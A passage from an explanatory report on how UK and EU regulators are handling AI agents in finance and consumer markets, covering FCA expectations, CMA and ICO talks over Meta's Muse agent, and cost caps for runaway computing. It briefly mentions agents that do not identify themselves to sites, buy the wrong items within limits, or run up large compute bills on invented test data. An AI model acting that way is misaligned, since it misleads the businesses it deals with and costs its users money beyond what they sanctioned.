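Banks can't do the first of these alone. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself when it visits the store, and a bank would have the same problem with any agent that logs in as its user.

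The FCA suggests that consumers either approve each transaction or let the agent work within limits set in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Both methods can fail. Yan found that people often approve actions they never requested. An agent can also stay under the limit and still buy the wrong thing.

The FCA gives firms more practical help in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice first published in October and updated on 1 December. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test their systems. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also emphasises that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Examples of good and poor practice can help a firm understand a vague duty, but they do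 not create new duties.

The FCA may itself want stronger powers. In July, it called for tougher AI rules as banks began to offer agents, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). It now plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", where companies and policymakers will work on how agents should fit into UK financial markets.

### What has changed and what is only expected

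A regulator's expectation can rest on binding law and still have changed nothing so far. The measures differ in both respects:

| Measure | Legal force | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| CMA's talks with Meta | Consumer law, but no formal order reported | New terms for Muse, with the changes unpublished |
| ICO's talks with ten AI developers | Data protection law | Changed data practices, according to the ICO |
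| ICO's monitoring of Muse | Voluntary | None published yet |
| Irish regulator's talks on training data | Promises, backed by the GDPR | Companies dropped plans to train on private messages |
| FCA's expectations | Binding where they restate existing rules | No enforcement case reported |
| OpenAI's new notification practice | Voluntary | More monitoring, according to OpenAI |
| NIST's and Singapore's frameworks | Voluntary | No measured effect on agents' mistakes |

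The clearest results came from private talks before a company launched a product or started training on new data. Talks can be much faster than a court case, and a company has a good reason to cooperate when the regulator can impose a large fine. But a formal decision normally comes with published reasons that other companies can follow and a court can review. If the CMA does not reveal what it objected to in Muse's terms, another provider may use the same clause.

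### Whether any rule covers runaway computing

None of the UK expectations reported so far limits how much computing an agent may use. They cover personal data, consumer protection and payments, so runaway computing matters to these regulators mainly when it also affects one of those areas. Suppose an agent on a free plan reloads the clinic's booking page all night. The user loses no money and the agent collects no new personal data, so it is hard to see which rule the provider has broken, even though the clinic pays for the extra traffic.

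Spain's data protection authority recommends limits on how many steps an agent can take, but its guide does so to protect personal data. An agent that wasted thousands of dollars on invented test data would fall outside the authority's remit.

A consumer billed for the waste may be able to challenge an unfair term or a misleading price. Businesses have much less protection, so the company with the runaway ledger agent would mostly have to rely on its contract with the cloud provider. The FCA's advice about preset limits would not help either, because it covers what an agent buys for a customer, not the tokens the agent uses while deciding.

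Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem before. After travellers came home to huge bills for mobile data, the EU required phone companies to limit data roaming charges to about €50 a month by default. The company has to warn the customer at 80% of the limit and stop the service at 100%, unless the customer chooses to continue. In the UK, mobile companies have had to offer customers a bill limit since 2018.

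A rule for agents could follow the same pattern, and would resemble the default caps that Willison proposes. A phone company can usually cut off a data connection soon after the customer reaches the limit, but cloud billing data can arrive too late for a provider to do the same. Regulators would have to require either faster usage data or software that reserves the money before each API call. They would also have to decide who pays when an agent exceeds the limit anyway.
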